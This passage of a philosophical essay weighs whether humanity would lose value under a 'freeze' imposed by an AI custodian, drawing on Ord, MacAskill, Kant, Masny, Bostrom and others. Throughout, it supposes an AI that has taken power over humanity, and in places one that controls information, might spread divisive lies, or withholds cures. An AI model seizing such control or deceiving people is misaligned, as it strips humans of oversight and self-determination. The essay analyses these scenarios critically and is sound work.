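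This would be much harder with very long lives. An income that rose by 1% a year for 1,400 years would grow about a million-fold. If it only doubled over that time, it would rise by about 0.05% a year, which hardly anyone would notice.

People might also stop minding stagnation. Friedman quotes Adam Smith's remark that everyone sooner or later gets used to "whatever becomes their permanent situation". Smith thought the mind returns to its usual tranquillity when a person expects no change. If he was right, stagnation may cause trouble mainly by disappointing people who expected to get richer, and those who grew up in the freeze would have no such expectation. Nearly all the modern evidence comes from people who had reason to expect growth, so it may exaggerate the harm a permanent freeze would do after the first generation or two.

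Social mobility could also help, and families can change places without any growth. Chinoy and colleagues found that people whose families had risen relative to others were less zero-sum in their thinking, but found little sign that people whose families had fallen were more zero-sum. If this pattern is causal and held under custody, a society in which some families rose and others fell would be less zero-sum overall than one in which every family kept its place. This is only a possibility, because the researchers don't know why the pattern exists.

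The custodian's presence could reduce rivalry or increase it. People who all depended on the same AI might feel the solidarity that Friedman sees in the 1930s. Or, if they couldn't challenge the custodian, they might turn on any neighbours it seemed to favour.

### Would moral gains decay or only stop?

Buchanan and Powell expect moral gains to erode if the old dangers return. In Tegmark's reversion scenario, where an AI returns the survivors to medieval farming, disease and hunger would be common again, and people would probably become less tolerant. A well-provisioned freeze would not bring those dangers back, so on this theory the gains could last.

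But Buchanan and Powell also argue that people need only believe they are in danger. Nazi propaganda presented Jews as a deadly infection, and a Third Reich teachers' manual told schools to teach the Golden Rule but to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". A demagogue under custody could claim that some group was secretly getting more than its share. This lie would be more persuasive if the total were fixed, because any extra for one group would have to come from the others. A custodian that controlled public information could suppress such lies, or spread them if it wanted people divided.

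Existing values would probably outlast the conditions that produced them. Buchanan and Powell give the example of the honour culture of the American South, which some researchers trace to herders who came from lawless regions where they had to defend their animals by force. It survived long after most Southerners no longer had herds to protect. Tolerance might likewise persist for a while, even if a freeze gradually undermined it.

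Chinoy and colleagues' survey gives mixed evidence on how long inherited tolerance might last. Compared with other Americans, immigrants scored 0.044 lower on the zero-sum scale and the children of immigrants 0.030 lower, but the grandchildren of immigrants scored almost the same as everyone else. Yet a family's economic rise in a person's grandparents' time had nearly as strong an effect as a rise in the person's own lifetime. Either way, a few generations of inherited tolerance would be little protection in a freeze that lasted thousands of years. Moral gains would survive that long only if people still lived in conditions that supported them.

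Further moral progress is less certain. Buchanan and Powell stress that safety and prosperity make inclusive morality possible but don't guarantee it. Past progress also depended on better moral concepts and reasoning, and on new ways to travel and communicate, which brought separate groups into contact. A freeze on technology would prevent any more such inventions, though people could keep the telephones and aircraft they already had. They could still improve their moral ideas if the custodian left them free to argue.

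If Friedman is right that moral progress needs rising living standards, free people would face the same problem when their growth ended. A freeze would only bring the problem forward by however long growth would otherwise have lasted.

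## Could people with fixed technology still work out what is good?

People whose technology never changed could still argue about how to live, if their custodian let them. Some philosophers want humanity to pause deliberately to do this. Toby Ord proposes that people first make themselves safe from existential catastrophe, then work out what kind of future would be best, and only then start creating it. He and William MacAskill call the second phase the long reflection.

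MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020) collects early statements of the idea. MacAskill starts from the view that people today are probably making moral mistakes as bad as Aristotle's defence of slavery. If humanity settled the stars before noticing these mistakes, it might never be able to correct them. Ord suggests spending centuries or more on reflection. MacAskill has mentioned 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion a million years. If the billion years that Earth might remain habitable were an 80-year life, 10,000 years would be about seven hours, and a million years about a month.

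Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that until humanity is safe, "the rest can wait". A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that some moral questions cannot wait, because the answers affect which risks matter most. Cremer and Kemp make a similar objection.

A comfortable freeze resembles the long reflection in that people are safe, have plenty of time and can't settle the galaxies by mistake. But Ord writes that during the long reflection "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold", and he compares it to the Renaissance. MacAskill expects people to enter it with far more technology, intelligence and scientific knowledge than they have now, and to postpone only large, irreversible steps. A freeze also postpones those steps, but it prevents many of the advances that MacAskill wants people to draw on as they reflect.

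People in the long reflection would also have the final say. MacAskill would like AIs to supply arguments and perhaps create informative new experiences, while people judge what is right, at least to begin with. He thinks it would be reckless to tell even an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it. Under custody, an AI makes the decision even if people can still argue about it. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), Ord said that an AI might keep humans alive because they were the most interesting thing within its reach, and that this would still be an existential catastrophe.

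### Evidence and experiments in living

Some moral mistakes are mistakes about facts. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed babies barely felt pain. Researchers helped change this by measuring stress hormones in the babies' blood. They needed no new moral principle, since everyone already thought it wrong to hurt babies needlessly. But if medicine had stopped developing before anyone could measure those hormones, surgeons might have continued to operate this way.

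A freeze at today's level would leave similar questions open, such as whether insects suffer or whether a computer could be conscious. Researchers would keep gathering evidence with brain scanners and microscopes for a while, but they would eventually run out of questions they could answer with those instruments. The custodian could tell them the rest, though they would have to trust its answers without being able to check them.

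Working out moral principles, such as how much parents owe their children, depends less on new instruments. Derek Parfit observed in *Reasons and Persons* that few people had studied non-religious ethics systematically before about 1960, so there may be a lot left to discover by thought alone. If one in a thousand of ten billion people worked on ethics full-time for 10,000 years, they would do 100 billion years of work, as much as 100,000 philosophers would do in a million years.

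People also find out what is good by trying it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because people are imperfect, there should be different "experiments of living" to show in practice what each way of life is worth. His own upbringing was such an experiment, since his father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's philosophy to work for the general happiness. At 20, Mill realized that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and he became depressed. Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he concluded that his education had neglected feeling.

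Experiments like this don't require new technology. Ten billion people could form 10,000 communities of a million, each with its own rules about property, marriage, work and government. If every community tried something new every 50 years, they would complete two million trials in 10,000 years.

The results would be hard to interpret. MacAskill has suggested that if people can move freely, their choices are some evidence of which societies are better. But a community could attract people by having no children and spending nothing on schools, even though it would die out without immigrants raised elsewhere. Some experiments would also be impossible, because nobody could try a life that required an enhanced mind. A custodian trying to preserve people as they are might forbid many ordinary experiments as well.

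### Who would advise them?

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the researcher Lukas Gloor imagines a very good place for one person to reflect on her values. She has a well-intentioned superintelligent adviser and can run copies of her own mind to learn what she would have valued if she had read the same philosophers in a different order. Gloor wants the adviser to be neutral but doubts it fully can be, because philosophy requires some method and the adviser would have to favour one from the start.

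Free people could reduce this problem by consulting several advisers built by different groups. A custodian that feared rivals would be very unlikely to let people build even one. They would depend on whatever adviser it gave them, and would struggle to find out whether that adviser was steering them.

Unlike a lone custodian, people in custody would have billions of equals to argue with, which would give them one advantage in working out what is good. MacAskill told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that people with total power are less likely to reflect well on their values, because reflection tends to come from interacting with others. Wiblin thought this was especially true of interactions between equals. An AI might not share this weakness of human dictators, and it could have copies of itself argue with one another, but copies that agree about nearly everything would be poor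 critics.

### If nobody can act on the answer

Gloor has argued that people exaggerate the value of leaving moral questions to their descendants. If thoughtful and compassionate people control the future, it will probably avoid the worst outcomes whether or not they resolve those questions. Most of the danger lies in futures where such people never get control, and their moral conclusions matter much less there. Custody can be one of these futures.

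People under AI custody could act on many of their conclusions about what is good. They could stop eating meat, divide housework more fairly or treat prisoners better without any new technology. But they couldn't decide what happened to the galaxies, or whether humanity should start developing again.

The value of people's reflection on those larger matters depends largely on whether the custodian might act on its conclusions. Suppose the frozen future is worth 1, but would be worth 10 if the custodian followed people's considered conclusions. If there is a 5% chance that it eventually does, their reflection adds 0.45 on average, nearly half the value of the frozen future without it.

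However, a custodian that wanted only good arguments could probably find them sooner by itself. If it thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human, as MIRI supposes, it could fit MacAskill's 10,000 years of reflection into one year. It would have a reason to wait for people only if it wanted to know what they would choose after long thought and couldn't predict the answer.

The conclusions would also be useful if the freeze ended, because people who had spent a thousand years working out what they wanted would be better prepared for freedom than people who had spent that time being entertained. Many philosophers think understanding is good in itself. If they are right, it would be worth having even if the custodian always ignored it.

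Being powerless under custody might even help people think about what is good, because they would have less to fight over. Ord told 80,000 Hours that people are not yet fighting over what the ideal future would be, but may do so fiercely once they realize they could bring it about.

### Would the debate go stale?

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) suspects that moral philosophy needs real situations to make progress. The debate over brain death offers some support. Once ventilators could keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working, doctors had to decide whether those patients were dead, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed a new definition of death. Philosophers had little reason to ask this question before ventilators existed. People with fixed technology would meet fewer new questions of this kind.

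But people in a frozen society would still face moral problems as they raised children, broke promises and quarrelled over who should govern the town. Stocker's doubt is strongest about decisions larger than any that people have faced, such as how to share out the galaxies, and free people would have no practice in those either.

Stocker also doubts that there is a single best future. Ord accepts that people may never agree, in which case he would settle for the best compromise they can reach. MacAskill has considered dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade, though he worries that if there is a right answer, many of them might fail to find it.

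A critic on the EA Forum fears that a pause in economic growth would make people worse at reasoning. False beliefs tend to make armies lose wars and companies lose money. Without this test, the critic argues, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or because people shamed anyone who doubted them. The critic also argues that people who could gain only at others' expense would use moral arguments to claim a larger share.

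This argument is more convincing about factual beliefs than moral ones. Merchants did not learn from competition that the Atlantic slave trade was wrong, and those who refused to take part lost the business. The critic replies that engineering and commerce train people to think carefully, and that philosophers benefit from living among such people. That seems plausible. The reply is a weak objection to Ord's proposal, since he expects most progress to continue, but a freeze would remove some of this training.

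Robin Hanson thinks that a long reflection would turn into a stifling regime. Millions of small choices can add up, within decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Whole cities came to depend on cars, for example, though nobody voted for that. Hanson argues that to prevent all such changes for centuries, the world would need a government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. He also thinks people would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. The reflection might go on forever if a small group could veto any proposal to end it.

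In reply to a similar worry, MichaelA says that the long reflection would stop people only from doing things that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. Ord wants as few binding international rules as safety allows, and suggests letting a large majority overturn some of them. These limits make the proposal less oppressive but also less protective, because the small choices people remain free to make may settle much of the future before the reflection ends. The proposal works best for a few conspicuous steps, such as sending ships to other stars, which a government could forbid without interfering in much else.

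A custodian would already have the power that Hanson fears. His point about habit applies even more strongly to a freeze, because after a few generations nobody would remember anything else. People might debate freely for 10,000 years and sincerely conclude that nothing should change. Neither they nor the custodian could easily tell whether they were right or had only grown used to the freeze.

A period of reflection that people never chose to end would still differ from a freeze that they couldn't end. Ord says that if humanity stays on a bad path for millions of years while still able to turn back, it has failed to achieve its potential but never lost it, and he does not count that as an existential catastrophe.

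### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one option among several. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He prefers this goal to aiming straight for a perfect society, because later generations tend to find earlier utopias appalling. He also thinks it isn't enough to fix urgent problems one at a time, since superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to choose between them. On this view, a society's ability to steer itself well is what matters. A long, stable period of debate is one way to do that, but a society might also steer well while continuing to act and change.

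In the essay, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want. He suggests that a society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, advanced technology, trade, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe. People would also need to keep many futures open and to debate in ways that let better arguments win over time.

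A rich custodian could provide abundance, peace and safety, and leave people free to argue. But a permanent freeze closes off most futures, so the people inside it can't be living in a viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future. Only someone who thought human life was already close to its best could disagree.

Keeping the future open may require firm rules. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he sometimes uses the term "lock-out" for locking in a deliberately open-ended process, as the US Constitution ideally does. His example is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Like a custodian's ban, this would stop people from doing something they might be able to do, but it would apply to a single step that is hard to reverse, and it would expire.

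### Growing up under a guardian

Immanuel Kant, in *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), described enlightenment as an escape from "tutelage", the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. He blamed laziness and cowardice, since it is easier to rely on a book, a pastor or a physician than to think for oneself. He argued that guardians add to the problem by warning people that it is dangerous to walk alone, although people would learn to do so after a few falls.

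People in AI custody would not deserve this blame at first, because they could have all the courage Kant asked for and still be unable to leave. After some generations, though, many might stop thinking for themselves because the custodian did it better, and their tutelage would then be partly their own fault.

Kant called it "a crime against human nature" for one generation to bind the next to stop extending its knowledge and correcting its errors. He would allow people to fix a religious creed for a short, definite time, provided they could criticize it in public. The long reflection lasts much longer than he had in mind, but it keeps every belief open to criticism and delays only certain actions. A permanent freeze on human knowledge would clearly break his rule. Kant added that a monarch has even less right to impose on a people what they may not impose on themselves.

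Yet Kant thought people could mature without getting rid of their ruler. He admired Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose policy he summed up as "Argue as much as you will, and about what you will, but obey!" Kant thought only a ruler with a large and disciplined army could safely say this, and he suggested that having less civil freedom could give people more freedom to think. A very secure custodian would be in Frederick's position. Kant expected free thinking to gradually make people more capable of handling freedom, and eventually to change how the government treated them.

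Kant's later life showed how fragile this arrangement was. Frederick died in 1786, and in 1794 his successor reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion. Kant promised to stop writing about the subject, and considered himself released from the promise when that king died in 1797. If an AI custodian withdrew people's freedom to argue, they could not count on outliving the custodian.

Growing up also requires learning responsibility, not just having the right opinions. People learn it partly by having others depend on them, and parents, nurses and mayors would still have plenty of that experience under custody. But nobody would learn to handle power over humanity's survival. In Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is old enough to get into trouble but not yet wise enough to have thought through how to act. A typical species lasts about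 a million years and ours has existed for about 200,000, which is equivalent to being 16 in an 80-year life.

Kant's point that people learn to walk by falling doesn't apply to dangers that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. A guardian could help people mature by preventing only those disasters, but if it removed every serious risk, they would not learn to handle danger themselves.

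A custodian might sincerely intend to step back once people were wise enough, but it would have little evidence that they could be trusted with dangerous technology until it let them handle some. It could begin with inventions whose failures people could survive and repair, then allow riskier ones as they learned to cope. That would mean starting to lift the freeze before people had shown they were ready for everything that might follow.

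## Is an improving history worth more than the welfare it contains?

Three possible histories of humanity each have ten periods of equal length, with the same number of people in every period. In the rising history, welfare starts at 1 and increases by one unit each period to 10. In the falling history, it drops from 10 to 1 at the same rate. In the flat history, it stays at 5.5. Welfare adds up to 55 in all three, so they are equally good by Ord's method of summing value over time.

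Masny writes in *The Shape of History* that many people feel strongly that a history of improvement is better than one of decline. Readers can test how strongly they feel this by raising the last period of the falling history from 1 to 2, which brings its total to 56. Someone who still prefers the rising history must think its shape is worth more than one unit of welfare. If shape does have value, a freeze is worse than the earlier estimates suggested, because it flattens a history that might have kept rising.

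### Does the order of events matter in a single life?

Most of the debate concerns individual lives. In his essay "Goods and Lives", the philosopher Michael Slote compares two politicians. One spends most of his career out of power, then wins high office late in life, does a great deal of good and dies in office. The other wins the same office young and also does much good, but soon loses power and never gets it back. Slote thinks we naturally see the late winner as more fortunate, and he concludes that good things count for more when they come late in life.

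Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, shares Slote's reaction but explains it differently. He suspects that a politician who could have ten good years in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else, would not mind which he got. The politician would start to care once he learned that the later success would follow a long climb and the earlier one would come just before a fall. For Velleman, the value of events depends on how they fit together in the story of a life. He imagines two lives with ten years of unhappy marriage followed by contentment. In the first, the person divorces and remarries happily. In the second, the couple's troubles lead to a better marriage. The days may be equally good in both lives, but the ten bad years are wasted only in the first.

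Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, tests whether improvement is good in itself by comparing two weekends. In the first, he watches football with a friend on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and is only slightly better on Sunday. In the second, he starts with the hangover and ends with the football. If improvement were good in itself, the second weekend would be better, but Dorsey thinks the order makes very little difference. He concludes that improvement is usually a sign of something else valuable, such as success in a long-term project. Joshua Glasgow, who thinks that gains are good and losses bad in themselves, accepts that the second weekend is better.

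The philosopher Fred Feldman argues that a hedonist need not give the shape of a life any value of its own. Hersch and Weltman summarize his argument in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*. If people notice the direction of their lives, they feel better or worse about it, and those feelings already count towards how well each moment goes. If they don't notice, it is implausible that the direction makes any difference to them. People do seem to enjoy a happy ending. In an experiment by Ross and Simonson (1991), 73% said they would be happier losing $15 and then winning $85 than the other way round. But the question was about how they would feel, so the answers fit Feldman's account and Glasgow's equally well.

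Hersch and Weltman also offer a simpler explanation for the preference. People want good things ahead of them and bad things behind them, and someone living a rising life is always in that position. This doesn't mean that they value the improvement itself. Suppose a genie offers to replace your last five years of suffering with five years of happiness. It would be strange to refuse just so that your life would still show an improvement.

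The genie example shows that total welfare matters more than whether welfare rises over time, which Glasgow can accept. Dorsey's weekend example is harder for him because the weekend seems better only in its trend, and that trend doesn't seem to matter. The most convincing examples of order adding value involve people succeeding at something they have worked on for a long time.

### Humanity is not one long life

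The same reasoning may not apply to history, although Ord's comparison of humanity to an adolescent suggests that it does. A woman who suffers in her youth and flourishes in old age enjoys the good years herself, whereas in the rising history the people whose welfare was 1 are dead long before anyone reaches 10.

This difference damages Velleman's explanation most. He thinks a person can redeem a misfortune by learning from it, so that it no longer spoils the story of their life. Masny replies that people today have learned a great deal from centuries of discrimination by race and sex, but that this learning doesn't cancel what the victims suffered. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, observes that philosophers often write about humanity as if it were a corporate entity, separate from the people who belong to it. Such an entity might have a history, but it can't be happy or miserable. An improving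 history therefore can't be better for humanity in the way an improving life might be better for the person living it.

An improving history might be better without being better for anyone. Masny tests this with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each human generation lays eggs and vanishes without trace before the next one hatches. Suppose that in one history storms and earthquakes become rarer over the centuries, so each generation lives better than the last, and in another they become more common, so each lives worse. Masny thinks the two histories are equally good, because no generation has any effect on another. He thinks the same of a world like ours where the only change is that fruit and vegetables slowly become tastier or blander.

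These examples suggest that improvement over time has no value of its own in history either. The nearest equivalent in history to a person's long struggle is work that one generation hands on to the next.

### Work that outlasts a generation

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) describes the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". This project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for scientific and philosophical understanding, the arts, and people's interest in the lives of their grandchildren. Adams thinks it matters how a future population got where it is, as well as how well its members live. He writes that people owe this project some loyalty, and that even visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect.

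Adams doesn't propose this as an extra quantity to add to total welfare. He doubts that anyone can rank whole futures overall when they contain different people in different numbers. On his view, a freeze is wrong partly because it is disloyal to something people have reason to carry on.

*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops a similar idea and separates projects that have a goal from those that don't. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so people can get closer to finishing it. Art has no such goal, and Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Keeping art going can be valuable, but Knutzen thinks it makes no sense to talk of completing it. He compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the runners who die before the finish still share in the win.

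The philosopher Samuel Scheffler is more concerned with people alive now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks the reader to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after the reader's death. He thinks many activities would then seem less worth doing, even though the reader's life would be no shorter. Cancer research is one example, since a cure might take longer than the researchers have left. If Scheffler is right, people's sense of what is worth doing depends on later generations more than they realize.

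A freeze would do less damage of this kind than an asteroid. People would still have descendants who could sing their songs and look after their gardens. It would most harm people whose work needs further discoveries to succeed. Their grandchildren, who never expected to take part in such work, would not be disappointed in the same way.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the appropriate response to this value is to try to sustain humanity. His argument doesn't rely on the claim that adding happy people makes the world better. It gives a strong reason to prefer a freeze to extinction, because a frozen humanity still exists. But it gives a reason to object to the freeze itself only if part of what makes humanity valuable is its ability to keep learning and creating. Finneron-Burns notes that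 Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity involves.

Masny thinks improvement adds no value of its own, but that it is bad when people destroy or neglect valuable things they have. Suppose one society becomes more equal because it happens to discover resources that mostly help the poor, while another starts out equal and loses its equality through neglect. Both are equal for the same length of time, but the society that lost its equality seems to have the worse history. This explains why decline is usually worse than improvement without giving any value to the direction of change itself.

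It also explains why standing still can be bad. People can preserve the *Mona Lisa* by leaving it alone, but they have to keep looking for better treatments to sustain the fight against malaria. Masny takes many generations without improvement as a sign that a society has neglected work of this kind.

### Hope, memory and fairness

The welfare scores already include hope and dread, as well as the pleasure or pain of looking back. People in the rising history can look forward to better lives for their grandchildren, while those in the falling history may dread what is coming, so anyone comparing the two will naturally picture more cheerful people in the rising one. But if people in the falling history score 9 in its second period, that score already accounts for any dread they feel. Giving the rising history extra credit for its hopeful people would count their hope twice. Hersch and Weltman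 make this objection about single lives.

This probably explains part of the intuition, though perhaps not all of it. Masny points out that people would also hope to discover that a long-dead alien civilization had improved rather than declined, even though they have no personal future at stake. The objection also doesn't apply to Adams's view, because a project can be unfinished whether or not anybody minds.

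Nick Beckstead has a different objection to theories that make the value of one period depend on others. He finds it hard to believe that ancient history is relevant, in the way they imply, to what people should do now. If slope mattered in itself, someone deciding how to help people in the year 3000 would first need to know how happy Bronze Age farmers were. This is a good objection to valuing the slope, but it is much weaker against valuing shared projects, since people need to know what their predecessors started if they want to finish it.

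Kant raised a problem about fairness in "Idea for a Universal History" (1784). He supposed that human reason could develop fully only over an immense series of generations, each passing its enlightenment to the next. He found it strange that earlier generations should toil for later ones, and that only the last should have the good fortune to live in the building the others had worked on. But he thought this was unavoidable in a species that survives while its members die.

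If someone could choose among the three histories, fairness would be a good reason to pick the flat one, because it has the same total welfare, equally shared. But that choice was never available, since nobody could have given Bronze Age farmers antibiotics. A freeze does nothing for the dead and prevents later people from living better than they did. Kant's worry is a reason not to sacrifice early generations for later ones, but it doesn't justify holding later ones back.

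An AI custodian could make that sacrifice. Suppose it had a cure for every disease but released only a few each century, so that every generation was healthier than the one before. Human history would show steady improvement, but billions would die of diseases the custodian could have cured. Masny raises this kind of problem for the view that an improving pattern is good in itself, which implies that there is some value in an improvement produced only by making earlier lives worse.

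Kant's image of the building might also suggest that people owe it to the dead to finish what they started. Knutzen is sceptical of arguments based on gratitude for past sacrifices, and he is right that hard work alone doesn't make a project worth completing. A freeze interrupts something important only if further knowledge or justice would be worth having regardless of those sacrifices.

Together, these objections refute the view that a history is better simply because it improves, but not the more modest view that people have valuable work in progress and that it is bad when someone stops it.

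### A finished plateau and an interrupted one

Suppose the rising history levels off at 5, so its scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, followed by five more periods at 5, for a total of 40. This might happen because people have learned and built everything they can, or because a custodian has closed their laboratories. The curve is identical in both cases, so its shape alone can't be used to tell them apart.

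The cases differ in what people could otherwise have had. If they have reached their limit, they lose nothing by staying there. If the custodian stopped them on the way to 10, they miss 15 units of welfare and leave their work unfinished. The usual method of adding up welfare counts only the missed welfare.

Knutzen imagines a humanity that reaches its limit a million years from now. People still have friends, make art and contemplate the quantum world, and each of their lives may be full of meaning. He thinks this future would lack another kind of meaning, because interesting and progressive change would have ended. That may be sad, but nobody would have done anything wrong by letting it happen. If free people would spend nearly all of a long future at such a limit, as in the earlier example of a thousand-year climb followed by 999,000 level years, then a free history and a frozen one are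 both almost entirely flat. They differ in how high the plateau is and whether people had finished developing when they reached it.

A custodian might also finish humanity's projects itself. If it completed physics and taught people the results, they would understand nature, and less would remain unfinished than if it kept the answers secret. They would miss the achievement of discovery, but Knutzen warns against caring too much about who makes the contribution. This approach works for projects with a definite end, such as eradicating malaria, but less well for building a just society, because people in custody have no say over who holds power.

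Masny's account also gives some support to a freeze, because free development destroys valuable things too. He regrets that the Industrial Revolution standardized languages and damaged the natural environment, though he thinks the escape from poverty outweighed those losses. A custodian trying to preserve people as they are might save hundreds of small languages that would otherwise die out. But Masny quotes Scheffler's remark that for a culture, "survival is successful change". If the custodian stopped people from inventing new words and stories, it would preserve only a record of those languages.

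### Would a high plateau be better than a low, rising path?

A generous custodian might raise people's welfare a great deal before freezing their development. Suppose it immediately lifts everyone to 8 and keeps them there for ten periods, for a total of 80. Free people would follow the rising history and total 55. To prefer freedom for those ten periods, someone would have to value the rise itself at more than 25 units, almost half the welfare that history contains. That seems far too much, especially to the people who would live at 1 or 2 instead of 8.

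The answer changes if history continues past the tenth period. Suppose free people then stay at 10. They gain two units per period on frozen people, so they close the 25-unit gap after another 12.5 periods. In a long future, the free path therefore has more total welfare, even if improvement has no value of its own. But if the custodian could raise frozen people to 10, free people would never catch up, and only the value of their projects could justify choosing freedom.

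### How much could shape add to the loss?

Hersch and Weltman report Glasgow's suggestion that a slope may always be worth less than the difference in welfare between the first and last moments. For the rising history, that is less than 9 units, or about 16% of the total, if each long period counts as a single moment. But suppose each year counts as a moment, and welfare rises from 1 to 10 over a thousand years and stays there until the millionth. The limit is still 9 units, out of a total of almost 10 million for each place in the population. Even on Glasgow's theory, then, slope would add less than a millionth to the value of a very long future.

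Unfinished projects could matter much more, because no such limit applies to them. Masny thinks that failing to sustain something is bad in proportion to how valuable it is, which is sensible but doesn't give a number. Suppose that carrying on humanity's projects is worth a fraction *b* of all the welfare in the open future, and that a freeze loses all of this extra value. If *W* is again the level of welfare that free people would have reached, compared with 1 in the freeze, the share of value lost over a long future is about

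1 − 1/(*W* × (1 + *b*)).

| Welfare without the freeze (*W*) | Loss from welfare alone | Loss if projects add 10% | Loss if projects add 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 24% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 93% |

If life could become ten times better, the projects hardly change the result, since the freeze has already destroyed most of the value. They matter most if life is already close to its best. In that case, someone who thinks people should understand the universe for its own sake has a reason besides lost welfare to object to a comfortable freeze.

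The figure of 50% is hard to defend for a very long future. Completing physics is a single achievement, however many people live afterwards, so it would have to be worth as much as trillions of good lives. A smaller figure is more plausible, though people who think knowledge and justice matter apart from anyone's welfare will disagree about how small. A strict hedonist would set *b* to zero. Adams would probably refuse to pick a number, and would object to the freeze anyway.

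## Is a freeze that humans choose better than one an AI imposes?

A million years of comfortable stagnation would leave people equally well off whether an AI imposed it or humans voted for it. Most people would probably still think the imposed freeze was worse, because nobody living under it had agreed to it. Writers have proposed several halts that humans would choose for themselves, from banning one kind of machine to ending most technological progress. Most of these writers want to prevent a disaster and do not object to progress in general.

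### Giving up dangerous research

Relinquishment means deliberately giving up a technology or a line of research. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for it in a well-known Wired essay (2000). He feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, so that a small group or a single accident could do enormous harm. He considered two other defences. People could flee into space, but they would leave most of humanity behind and might take the danger with them. Engineers could build shields, such as an artificial immune system for the biosphere, but a faulty one might attack what it was built to protect. Joy concluded that people should limit their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

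Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended to other countries. This is less encouraging than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for almost twenty years. Citizens also lose little they want when governments give up weapons, whereas giving up genetics would mean losing medicines. Joy acknowledged that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work, and that people would lose some privacy to inspections.

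The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but not his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers had cancelled all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the methods. He also thought a broad ban would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which nanotechnologists, for example, would agree not to build machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Any replicating machine they built would need to get its instructions from a secure central server.

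This rule would leave nearly all science unrestricted, but the people most likely to cause a disaster are the least likely to follow it. Kurzweil therefore wanted regulators and computer-assisted surveillance as well. He estimated that the harm from computer viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks, and he took some comfort from that. But people might not recover from even one engineered plague, as they can from thousands of computer viruses.

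The environmentalist Bill McKibben gave a different reason to stop in *Enough* (2003), where he argued that people cannot keep growing in reach and power forever. He thought life gets its meaning from human limits, especially mortality. According to The Nation's *Germline Warfare*, he would keep antibiotics and computers and welcome steady progress in medicine, but would not allow genetic changes that descendants inherit. His examples of restraint were China's rejection of large sailing ships in the fifteenth century, Japan's rejection of guns, and the Amish, who keep telephones out of their homes.

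Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Enough Already*, replied that Chinese and Japanese rulers had made those choices to protect their own power. Japan's peasants did not choose to give up firearms; "their masters did it for them". The Amish do choose for themselves, but members can leave, and the community doesn't stop outsiders from using telephones. Bailey concluded that each person should decide which technologies to use. This is a good answer to McKibben's worry about meaning, because one person's long life does not make another's meaningless. It doesn't answer Joy's worry, because one person's decision to release a contagious pathogen affects everyone else.

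The geneticist Eric Lander suggested a ban that would be easier to reverse. The Nation reports that although he wasn't sure inheritable genetic changes would always be wrong, he wanted to prohibit them so that society would have to repeal the ban before anyone tried them.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck. For example, nuclear bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to build one, governments could not have kept the secret for long, and people would have destroyed many cities.

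He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features.

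- States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens.
- No world institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual". In a population of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, the rest would still destroy eight cities.

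Some black balls could cause destruction even if nobody wanted it. A new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, or an activity that slightly benefited each person might ruin the climate once billions did it.

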